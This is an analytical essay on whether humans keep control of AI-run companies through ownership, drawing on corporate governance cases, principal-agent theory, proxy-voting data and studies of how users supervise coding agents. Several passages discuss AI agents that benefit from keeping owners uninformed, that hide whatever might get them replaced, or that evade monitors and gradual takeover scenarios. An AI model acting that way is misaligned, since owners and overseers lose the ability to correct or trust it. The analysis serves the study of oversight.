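Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the company's directors but owns nothing of value, so a total of capital gives it no weight. Anthropic explains that the law already allowed its directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public. The trustees choose their own successors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their control comes from choosing directors, who can dismiss the managers.

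The trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors does not guarantee it control of the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, before the listing. The trust had elected three of the six remaining directors, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie, so the trust could have lost a split vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing papers as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If his reading is right, the group that can decide the trust's powers includes employees who vote through a class of share with no claim to income.

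A dispute at OpenAI in 2023 tested a board of this kind. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and the investors who had supplied the money, chiefly Microsoft, had no seat on it. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

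The board clearly had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The employees had no such right, but most of them threatened to move to Microsoft, and the company was worth little without them, so the directors could not make the dismissal last. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened, and the directors might have held out if they had been willing to let the company collapse. Even so, a register of legal offices would have identified the wrong people as in control that week, and a register of shares would have missed the employees. Their leverage came from the company's need for their work, which an AI-run firm would not have. The parties best placed to force such a firm's board to change course would probably be those who supply its money and chips.

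In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds a special Class N stock. The Foundation also owns about 26 per cent of the company as ordinary equity. At the end of 2025, this stake and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Its control does not depend on that equity. As Bracy (2026) observes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, the Foundation could sell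 the whole 26 per cent and still choose the board.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, under the Delaware terms, directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. The main weakness, according to the article, is that the Foundation and the company have almost identical boards, whose members largely defer to Altman. The right to supervise is therefore of limited use, because the board members would be supervising themselves. The campaign group Not For Private Gain adds that the nonprofit is not the only body that can dismiss directors. In September 2026 the group was still waiting for OpenAI's first report on its compliance with the terms (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

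According to Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. The third is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing the Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism. Fortune calls that arrangement a spectacular failure. Two of the three boards have lost a serious fight. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give little reason to assume that the guardians' legal rights will hold up in practice.

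### Where the compute sits

Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, but they still have some power over it, because Anthropic rents most of its computing power from other companies. The October filing lists $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Seven companies bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. One of the five, Broadcom, also agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay the rent on Broadcom's equipment. The loans cost 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic borrows during a period of breach.

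Contracts like these set when Anthropic can draw money, which deliveries release it, and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. Grossman and Hart's argument suggests that whoever owns the machines decides anything the contracts don't cover. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But the rights give a supplier leverage that has little to do with its share of the votes, which is zero, or even its share of the capital.

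### What a capital share can say about control

A share of capital is a fair guide to who gets paid and a rough guide to who can threaten to withhold money. OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023, but their pressure still counted. A share of capital is a poor guide to who can appoint, dismiss or overrule, because companies can assign those rights to anyone. Even as a guide to who gets paid, the human-held share depends on how "human" is defined. The OpenAI Foundation has human directors but, as a charity, no owners. If a statistician counts it as non-human, at most 74 per cent of OpenAI is human-owned, although people run all of it. If the statistician counts it as human because its directors are, the figure for capital depends on who sits on a board, and an analyst would have to check the boards of every charity and trust that owns shares.

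To find out who controls companies, analysts would have to trace voting and appointment rights company by company, as the ownership studies did. Humans could hold 87 per cent of the capital and have no control, as in the chain of 51 per cent stakes. Even a human-held share of 100 per cent, measured by value, would not rule out control by something other than people. If the founders' company passed to an AI system that no human owned, that system would cast 50.1 per cent of Anthropic's general votes and elect three of its directors. The human-held share of Anthropic's capital would not change, because the Class F share carries no claim on that capital.

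## How delegation and missing information weaken an owner's say

An owner can hold every share and every vote in a company and still have little say in it, because whoever runs the company knows more about it than she does. Principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies this problem, calls the person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't, which economists call information asymmetry. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on proving good faith, and the loss that remains despite both.

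### How an uninformed owner approves

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how an owner can lose her say while keeping all her rights. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. In their model, a principal has formal authority and an agent looks for projects on her behalf. The principal could own a chain of hotels, for example, and the agent could be the AI system that runs it.

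1. Several projects are possible, and at first they all look alike. One would bring the owner her highest profit, and one would suit the agent best. Some are so bad that nobody would choose a project blindly.
2. Both sides investigate. The owner learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. A higher probability takes more effort.
3. If the agent has learned the answer, it proposes the project that suits it best.
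4. An informed owner picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed. An uninformed owner approves the proposal, because on average it brings her something and her own blind choice might be a disaster. If neither side has learned anything, nothing happens.

The agent therefore decides whenever it is informed and the owner is not, which happens in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. Suppose the agent learns the answer nine times in ten, so *e* = 0.9. If the owner studies her business closely and *E* = 0.6, the agent makes 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of decisions. If she stops following the business and *E* falls to 0.05, the agent makes 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86 per cent. Her formal authority is the same in both cases. She could refuse any proposal, and the company's files would show her approval on every project.

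How much this hurts her depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, written here as *a*. It is the fraction of her best payoff that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she receives this fraction of her best payoff:

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*.

| Owner's chance of being informed | Agent decides | Owner's payoff if *a* = 0.95 | Owner's payoff if *a* = 0.3 |
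|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0.6 | 36% | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| *E* = 0.05 | 86% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

An owner whose agent wants nearly what she wants loses only 0.08 by not watching it, and the time she saves may outweigh that loss. If the agent's aims are far from hers, she loses more than half of what she had. The harm from delegation therefore depends on *a*, which ownership records do not contain.

In the model, owners would also check less as their agents improve, because a small increase in *E* brings the owner a gain proportional to 1 − *ae*. If *a* is 0.95 and the agent's chance of being informed rises from 0.5 to 1, this factor falls from about 0.53 to 0.05, so a sensible owner almost stops checking. If *a* is 0.3, it only falls from 0.85 to 0.70, and she should keep checking. But she has to know *a* to tell these cases apart. If *e* is 0.9 and she believes that *a* is 0.95 when it is really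 0.3, she will estimate the value of checking at a fifth of its true value.

Aghion and Tirole find that managers in a human firm show more initiative when owners interfere less, because managers who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. Owners would not get this benefit from an AI system that investigates just as thoroughly whether or not it gets its way.

### Why owners stop looking

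Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give a subordinate real authority while the boss keeps formal authority. One is overload, since a boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. They find that a well-run firm will take on more subordinates than its head can comfortably supervise, because doing so makes the head's promise to leave them alone believable. Another is urgency. If a product will be obsolete in a month, three weeks of checking would use up most of its value, so the boss approves it after a cursory look. An AI-run firm could have thousands of agents making decisions that expire within minutes.

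Splitting a company among many owners gives each one less reason to investigate its decisions. If a bad decision will cost the company $1 billion, someone who owns a millionth of the shares will lose $1,000, which is less than an investigation would cost, and can't stop the decision alone. But having more owners can improve supervision if each can learn a little for free. If 100 owners each have an independent 5 per cent chance of discovering the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Cheap AI analysts might bring small shareholders closer to this situation, although whoever found the problem would still have to persuade the others.

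The agent may also prefer the owner to stay ignorant. Suppose the owner's favourite project would give the agent 80 per cent of its best payoff. The agent gets that 80 per cent if she is informed, but if she is uninformed it gets its full payoff whenever it has learned the answer, which is 90 per cent of the time when *e* = 0.9. On average the agent does better if she knows nothing, even though they largely agree. The more often the agent is informed, the closer its aims must be to hers before it gains from telling her what it knows. This reasoning assumes that the agent acts on its own payoff. Developers could train an AI system to report honestly regardless, but the owner would need to know whether they had succeeded.

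The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital would not keep humans in control of an economy run by AI, partly because investors know much less than managers about the companies they own. Investors often hold shares in hundreds of companies and have little reason to study any of them, while managers concentrate on one. What happens inside a company also depends on personal relationships and internal structures that outsiders can't easily read. In Millidge's view, ownership therefore mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. AI systems that found and run companies would have a greater advantage over investors than human managers do, since they would probably be smarter and faster, coordinate better with each other, and work in new industries that investors barely understand. Millidge concludes that humans could irreversibly lose control in practice well before they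 lose ownership.

Shareholders direct very little, and many know nothing about the companies they own, but on the whole they do well. In the model, this is a low *E* with a high *a*. But *a* is high for reasons specific to human managers. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, careers and contractual rules as ways to raise congruence, and show that a manager with a large enough profit bonus will recommend the owner's favourite project over a personal one. Recruitment and bonuses have no clear equivalent for an AI system, whose aims depend mainly on how its developer trained it.

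How closely a company's aims match its owners' also depends on what the owners want. Dividends show that a company serves shareholders who want profit, but not how it would respond if they wanted something else.

### How little shareholders direct now

Shareholders of American companies can vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders, mostly by sending in a ballot known as a proxy. In the 2025 voting season, institutions owned 71 per cent of shares and individuals 29 per cent, according to figures from Broadridge, a company that processes these votes (Morrison 2025, *Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends*). Individuals voted only 28 per cent of their shares, the lowest level in nine years, while institutions voted 76.6 per cent (Tae, Callan and Donowitz, *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*). Individuals therefore voted about 8 per cent of all shares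 (0.29 × 0.28) and cast about 13 per cent of the votes.

Most shareholder votes favour the board's nominees and pay plans. Directors won 91.8 per cent of the votes on average in 2025, and 473 of 22,797 fell short of a majority. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports average support of 91.4 per cent for executive pay in the first half of 2026, with fewer than one pay plan in a hundred voted down. High approval is weak evidence of who is in charge, because an informed owner who likes a proposal and an uninformed owner who trusts the board both vote for it.

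Shareholders mostly failed when they tried to set the direction themselves. Support for their proposals rose to 27.9 per cent in 2026 while the number of proposals fell (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Westcott counted 30 proposals that won a majority, down from 55 the year before. At Alphabet, Google's parent, where the founders hold shares with extra votes, a proposal on how the board oversees AI received 3.7 per cent support.

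Shareholders may also find it harder to make proposals. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, proposed to drop the federal rule on these proposals and leave them to state law and each company's governing documents. When Dell moved its legal home to Texas in 2026, it adopted a rule that shareholders must have held $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the company for at least six months before they can submit a proposal.

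Many people hold shares only through funds, whose managers normally cast the votes. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy. Vanguard (2026) offers this choice to investors in funds worth about $4 trillion, and more than half a million have used it, over six times as many as before. Vanguard applies the policy they choose, so they have some say over the principles but cannot direct any particular vote. Exxon Mobil offers individual shareholders a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. Westcott puts the shares involved at about 3 per cent of the total. New York City's pension funds asked Exxon to add other options, and 23.5 per cent of the votes supported the request. Shareholders who give the standing instruction vote at every meeting without examining the proposals, and they leave the decision to the board they are supposed to be judging.

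Fund managers in turn delegate to proxy advisers, firms that study the ballots and recommend how to vote. The largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In 2026, pay plans that ISS opposed received 74 per cent support on average, well below the overall average. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) also found that results differed sharply between proposals ISS backed and those it opposed. These gaps don't prove that ISS changed the votes, because it tends to object to plans that investors would dislike anyway. Westcott thinks ISS's influence is shrinking.

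AI has begun to take over this work. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm dropped both advisers in the United States and replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI platform. Fortune (2026) puts the arm's client assets at more than $7 trillion, while the law firm Paul, Weiss gives about $4 trillion under management and calls it the first large manager to drop the advisers. The change followed state investigations, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*, and an executive order against the advisers' influence.

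Accounts of Proxy IQ differ on how much say it leaves to portfolio managers. Fortune describes a manager that will "rely solely" on the platform. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) says that it analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. If the portfolio managers read the analysis and often disagree, the platform has raised their *E*, perhaps above what it was when they followed an outside adviser. If they approve nearly every recommendation, the platform has real authority over the votes. A saver in such a fund is then two steps from the decision, and the company holding the vote may itself be run by AI.

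Voting will become harder for outsiders to follow as more managers bring it in-house. In *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) describe voting influence as more fragmented, and Saffari calls the voting environment less transparent.

### How closely people supervise AI agents

Software developers have handed more work to AI than shareholders have, and the companies that supply their tools can measure how closely developers supervise it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes and runs code on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before each action.

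Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. That would fit a behaviour Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping, in which a superior deliberately stays out of minor matters and steps in on important ones. Such a superior has more control than a count of approvals would suggest.

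The same study covered nearly a million actions that AI agents took through Anthropic's programming interface. Some human involvement was apparent in 73 per cent of them. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex, so people supervised less on tasks they probably understood less well. But Claude made these classifications, the data cover one company's customers, and about half of the actions were software engineering. Anthropic also would not be able to see human review further downstream.

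A high approval rate may reflect a trustworthy agent or a careless user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see, as attentive people would if nearly all the requests were safe. To test whether people pay attention to such requests, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

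The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly, since it was introducing a replacement. Still, the decline within a session is the overload effect in the model, and it appeared even though the testers knew they were being evaluated. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the same problem in companies, where human review of every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

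Claude Code users looked harder at broader questions, rejecting 39 per cent of whole plans presented for approval, against 3 per cent of individual requests. Rejecting a plan clearly directs the work, and an owner might likewise keep a real say in a firm by judging a few large plans carefully and ignoring the rest. This works only if the plans reveal what she would object to. Officials who approve AI recommendations face a similar limit.

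### Hiring AI to watch AI

If people are poor supervisors, owners could have AI do the supervising. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own test, which ran the 1,053 dangerous commands past an automated checker. The checker blocked 89 per cent of them, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that a human had approved and let through 6 that a human had stopped. In August Anthropic made the checker the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so Claude Code users on those plans who keep the default now delegate both the work and the routine checking to AI.

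Aghion and Tirole explain why this may work for dangerous commands and fail elsewhere. In their model, nobody knows beforehand which project is the right one. They contrast this with situations such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking always improves behaviour. Wiping a company's database is like embezzlement in this respect. But a checker would need to know what the owner wants to judge whether a hotel chain should sell its old buildings to pay for robots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

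A checker is also an agent, with its own degree of congruence with the owner. The owner with *E* = 0.05 and an agent with *a* = 0.3 receives 0.31 of her best payoff. She could hire an AI supervisor that learns the right answer 89 per cent of the time and chooses for her when she is uninformed. If the supervisor's aims match hers exactly, her payoff rises to about 0.92. If the supervisor's choices are also worth only 0.3 to her, it rises only to about 0.33. Adding supervisors helps if their mistakes are independent. Two independent checkers that each miss 11 per cent of problems would together miss about 1 per cent, but two copies of the same model might miss the same 11 per cent.

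The reply therefore holds when the owner can describe the wrongs in advance and has some independent reason to trust the supervisor, and when the supervisor differs enough from the system it watches. An owner can meet these conditions without understanding her business, so the reply is a serious one. But she does need to trust something she has not checked herself, and a careful owner with limited attention would examine the supervisor before the business.

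### The power to dismiss

Owners could also keep their influence without watching their agents closely, because an agent that fears dismissal will avoid giving them a reason for it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s. Shareholders who almost never remove anyone might therefore still shape what managers do.

In 2026, for example, Starboard Value, an investment fund known for campaigning against managements, pressed the travel company TripAdvisor to introduce AI faster and cut costs. TripAdvisor settled without a vote by giving the fund four seats on a board of ten. Starboard was a determined investor with a clear demand, though, and Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that the number of such campaigns fell sharply that year. The case also shows owners using their influence to hand more of a company to AI, a choice that competition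 may encourage.

Small shareholders have less power to threaten directors. In many American companies, even a director who loses an uncontested election can stay on. Proposals in 2026 to make such directors leave within nine months averaged 14.8 per cent support, according to Westcott.

The threat of dismissal deters an agent only if the owner is likely enough to find out what it did. Suppose an agent gains 10 by pushing through its own favourite project and loses 50 if the owner finds out and dismisses it. The chance of discovery must then be above 10/50, or 20 per cent, to deter the agent. The testers in Anthropic's study would have fallen short of that even when fresh, while the automated checker would have easily exceeded it. Owners who rely on dismissal therefore still need people or tools that can detect when an agent has acted against their interests.

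Dismissing the agent must also cost the owner less than keeping it. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where the agent can act without prior approval and the principal can pay to reverse the decision afterwards. If a reversal costs $10 million, the principal will tolerate any smaller loss, and an agent that knows this can keep losses just below that amount. Reversal could be expensive in an AI-run firm because the system may be the only one that understands how the business works. After OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, which would have made the dismissal expensive.

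Finally, the threat of dismissal works only if a better replacement is available and the agent cares about losing its position. A human manager fears losing income and reputation. An AI system may have no such stake, in which case the threat does nothing and only its training keeps it faithful. If it does want to stay, it has reason both to behave well and to hide whatever might get it replaced. Another copy of the same model would have the same aims, so the owner's power to dismiss is most useful when several developers offer substantially different systems and she can switch between them without interrupting her business.

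## Why competition may favour owners who stop directing

Watching an AI agent, hiring a second one to check it and keeping a replacement ready all cost an owner time or money. If owners who skip these precautions earn more than owners who take them, a growing part of all wealth will belong to people who have stopped directing it. The argument that this will happen has four steps:

1. AI systems that run a business alone decide better or faster than AI systems under human supervision.
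2. Owners who delegate everything therefore earn higher returns than owners who keep making or checking decisions.
3. Owners reinvest most of their earnings, so the difference in returns compounds.
4. Capital that no human directs therefore comes to make up most of the total, although every owner is still human.

### Selection without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists could predict what firms do when managers cannot foresee the results of their choices. Alchian's answer was that profitable firms survive, whatever reasoning or luck made them profitable, and firms that lose money disappear. In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, every traveller still moving is on that road. Owners who let AI run their companies could come to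 dominate an economy in the same way, whether they had studied the question or were too lazy to supervise.

Alchian added that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals. An owner who supervises AI therefore falls behind only if some rival does not supervise its AI.

Later economists tested the idea in formal models and found that it holds under some conditions. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) reviews the results. If one trader's way of saving and investing makes their share of wealth grow faster than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. But saving matters as well as skill, so a skilled investor who spends freely can lose out to a mediocre one who saves more. Prices also shift as capital changes hands, which can affect which firms are profitable, and inefficient firms sometimes drive out efficient ones.

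Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible future event, favour traders with accurate beliefs, other things being equal. This can fail in incomplete markets. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that better-informed traders choose to spend more now and save less, which shrinks their own share of wealth. Real markets are incomplete, so AI that makes better decisions would not be certain to win. Owners who wrongly believed that AI could run their companies might also gain ground, if their confidence led them to invest more than cautious owners did.

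*Economy of Minds* (2026) proves a version of the result for AI agents that bid against each other for the right to work on a task. Agents that regularly bid more than the work is worth go bankrupt, while those that bid less can build up wealth. The theorem assumes that similar tasks keep coming up and that their payoffs stay the same. Survival in this setting depends on a task's market payoff, which need not match what any owner wants.

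The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied this kind of reasoning to whole companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's story, software that helps managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies then trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and machinery, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They still sell people plenty of cheap goods, but their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The web eventually uses up resources that people need to live.

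Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how supervision might disappear inside one company. People check the AI's work carefully at first, then stop because they haven't had to correct it for months. They give it vaguer goals, and later a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks also makes the stronger claim that competition will favour selfish AI agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will do better whenever it can do so unnoticed. The four-step argument doesn't depend on this claim, since owners could stop directing even if every agent were honest.

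### How fast the balance would shift

Suppose that owners who delegate everything to AI hold 10 per cent of all wealth and that it grows by 20 per cent a year. The other 90 per cent belongs to owners who still direct their companies, and it grows by 10 per cent. Starting from a total of 100:

| Year | Delegated wealth | Directed wealth | Delegated share | Human-held share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 100% |
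| 10 | 62 | 233 | 21% | 100% |
| 25 | 954 | 975 | 49% | 100% |
| 50 | 91,004 | 10,565 | 90% | 100% |

The two are equal when (1.20/1.10)^*t* = 90/10, which gives

*t* = ln 9 / ln(1.20/1.10) ≈ 25 years.

The owners who kept directing are nearly eleven times richer by then, so they may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. If delegated wealth grew by 11 per cent instead of 20, it would take about 243 years to reach half of all wealth, long enough for other events to change the outcome. Part of the advantage may also come from outcompeting slower rivals, who become scarcer as delegated wealth grows. If the gap shrank in proportion to the share of wealth that people still direct, delegated wealth would reach half after about 35 years and nine-tenths after about 150 years.

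Spending also slows the growth of an owner's wealth. If delegating owners spent a twelfth of their wealth every year and the others spent nothing, both groups' wealth would grow equally fast, because 1.2 × 11/12 = 1.1. Selection therefore most favours owners who neither direct their capital nor spend it, although these are the two main ways an owner can use wealth to change anything.

### Whether AI does better alone

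Researchers have run hundreds of experiments that bear on the first step. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find these experiments and combine their results, and its October run covered 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

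That average mixes tasks at which people are better with tasks at which AI is better. An earlier review by the same researchers, which covered 106 experiments and mostly older kinds of AI, separated them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams in that review did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone where the human was stronger, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people working with AI were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 73 per cent for AI alone. If AI becomes better than people at most business decisions, these results suggest that people who overrule it will usually make things worse.

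Other evidence is less favourable to AI working alone. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) replied to the earlier review that teams can do better when people get the chance to learn. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-led teams did worse than AI-assisted teams at checking whether social science results could be reproduced. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better when they divided the work, although the researchers call this result exploratory.

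An owner can divide the work with AI by choosing the goals and leaving the rest to it, without second-guessing each decision. Most of the losses in the experiments came from joint judgements, such as a person deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. These losses are a reason for owners to stop correcting the AI's decisions, but not to stop setting its goals. The experiments also measured performance on particular tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates don't establish effects on how organisations perform over time.

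Attempts to let AI run a whole business test the claim more directly, and most have lost money. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave it an AI "chief executive" to set targets. According to The Decoder, the shop then made money. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the AI chief executive's other effects were mixed.

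People exploited a similar weakness away from Anthropic's office. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

Andon Labs went on to open a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona, which gave orders to human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity, the hiring advertisements and the permit for outdoor tables, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and on some days forgot to order bread. An Andon Labs employee blamed its limited memory of past orders. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget within a month and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of that spending covered setup, but the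 café was still not profitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model were at least as high as the takings.

At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, a Claude-based manager called Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, and AI agents still have difficulty acting without a prompt (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The shop therefore depended on people even for actions that headlines credited to AI. The shop was losing money in September, though its employees were content (Schäfer,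 *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*).

AI has done better in simulation. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs an imaginary vending business, the best models earned thousands of dollars on average, while a human earned $844, according to the AI company IntuitionLabs. Results varied widely between runs, and some models broke down as the record of past events grew longer.

None of the real shops was compared with a similar shop run by a human, or by a human working with AI, so their losses don't show which arrangement is best. A badly located café would lose money under any manager. But the losses do show that removing people from small retail was not yet clearly profitable in 2026. The claim that competition favours owners who stop directing looks stronger for decisions that AI already makes better than people, and weaker for whole companies, where memory and resistance to manipulation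 matter. That may change quickly, since the shop in Anthropic's office improved in less than a year.

The café also gives reason to doubt the second step. Better decisions make an owner richer only if the owner keeps the gain. If every company can hire the same AI, competition will pass much of that gain to customers through lower prices, and the seller of the AI may take some of the rest in fees. Mona's owners paid the model's supplier even on days when hardly anyone bought coffee.

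### What it costs to keep a say

Davidson argues that competition rewards owners who delegate to AI systems, but does not require those systems to own anything. People could therefore keep their wealth while no longer directing how it is used. All the wealth in the table above belongs to people, but whether they have lost influence depends on whether the owners who delegate could still change what their capital does, and how much they would lose by doing so.

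Directing a company can cost its owner money in two ways: the owner may pay to check the AI agent that runs it, and may give up profit to pursue other goals. A faithful agent removes most of the cost of checking, but the owner still gives up profit by pursuing other goals. A common objection to the production web leaves out this second cost. It holds that a company with a faithful AI would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce just as efficiently, so it is hard to see why the company would ever act against its shareholders. The objection is right that a faithful agent may cost no more to run than an unfaithful one.

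Suppose the family that owns the shipping company tells its AI to keep out of the Arctic, and this cuts the growth of its wealth from 20 per cent a year to 15. The AI obeys perfectly. After 25 years the family has about a third of the wealth it would otherwise have had, and rivals with fewer scruples or less obedient AIs have taken much of the trade. The family's own ships have stayed out of the Arctic, and its wealth has still grown about 33-fold, so it has kept some influence. But its wishes now govern a smaller part of the world's shipping, even though the human-held share of capital is the same as it would have been without the instruction.

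Losses to unfaithful agents slow this process. If one in twelve delegating owners lost everything each year to a faulty or disloyal agent, delegated wealth would grow no faster than directed wealth. If one in fifty did, the halfway point would only be delayed from 25 years to 33. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of companies that AI agents would run, similarly predicts that a company sharing control with agents whose goals don't fit its own will eventually run out of assets and be unable to buy compute.

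Bankruptcy removes agents that lose money, but it doesn't remove agents that make money in ways their owners would dislike. Harm to outsiders doesn't count against a company unless the law makes someone pay for it. Limited liability also means that shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so if a company with $50 million of assets has an AI that causes $1 billion of damage, the victims bear most of the loss. Compulsory insurance could make companies pay for that risk, because an insurer would charge more for companies that nobody can stop, or refuse to cover them. An annual premium of a twelfth of the company's value would wipe out the advantage in the example. Courts would first have to recognise the harm, and Critch expects that to be difficult when the companies' prices are so low, because American competition law judges companies largely by whether consumers are worse off.

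The most direct remedy is a law requiring every company to keep a person who can redirect or stop its AI. By Alchian's reasoning, a rule that slows all companies equally puts none of them at a disadvantage. Critch makes a related point about a group walking to a restaurant, where persuading everyone to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

The rule has to cover nearly everyone, though. If it covers 99 per cent of wealth, and the exempt 1 per cent grows at 20 per cent a year while the rest grows at 10, the exempt part reaches half of the total in 53 years instead of 25. Each tenfold cut in the exempt share adds roughly another 27 years. In practice, owners would also move capital to wherever the rule didn't apply. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules boom, while stricter ones give way or become less important.

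Far fewer parties might have to agree if the rule applied to the sellers of AI. Millions of companies may run on models from a handful of developers, and a developer can change how closely all its customers supervise an agent, as Anthropic did in August when it changed one default setting in Claude Code. A few developers could likewise agree not to sell systems that no human can redirect. The agreement would hold only while owners had no comparable system to switch to, so a single capable model that anyone can download and modify could undo it.

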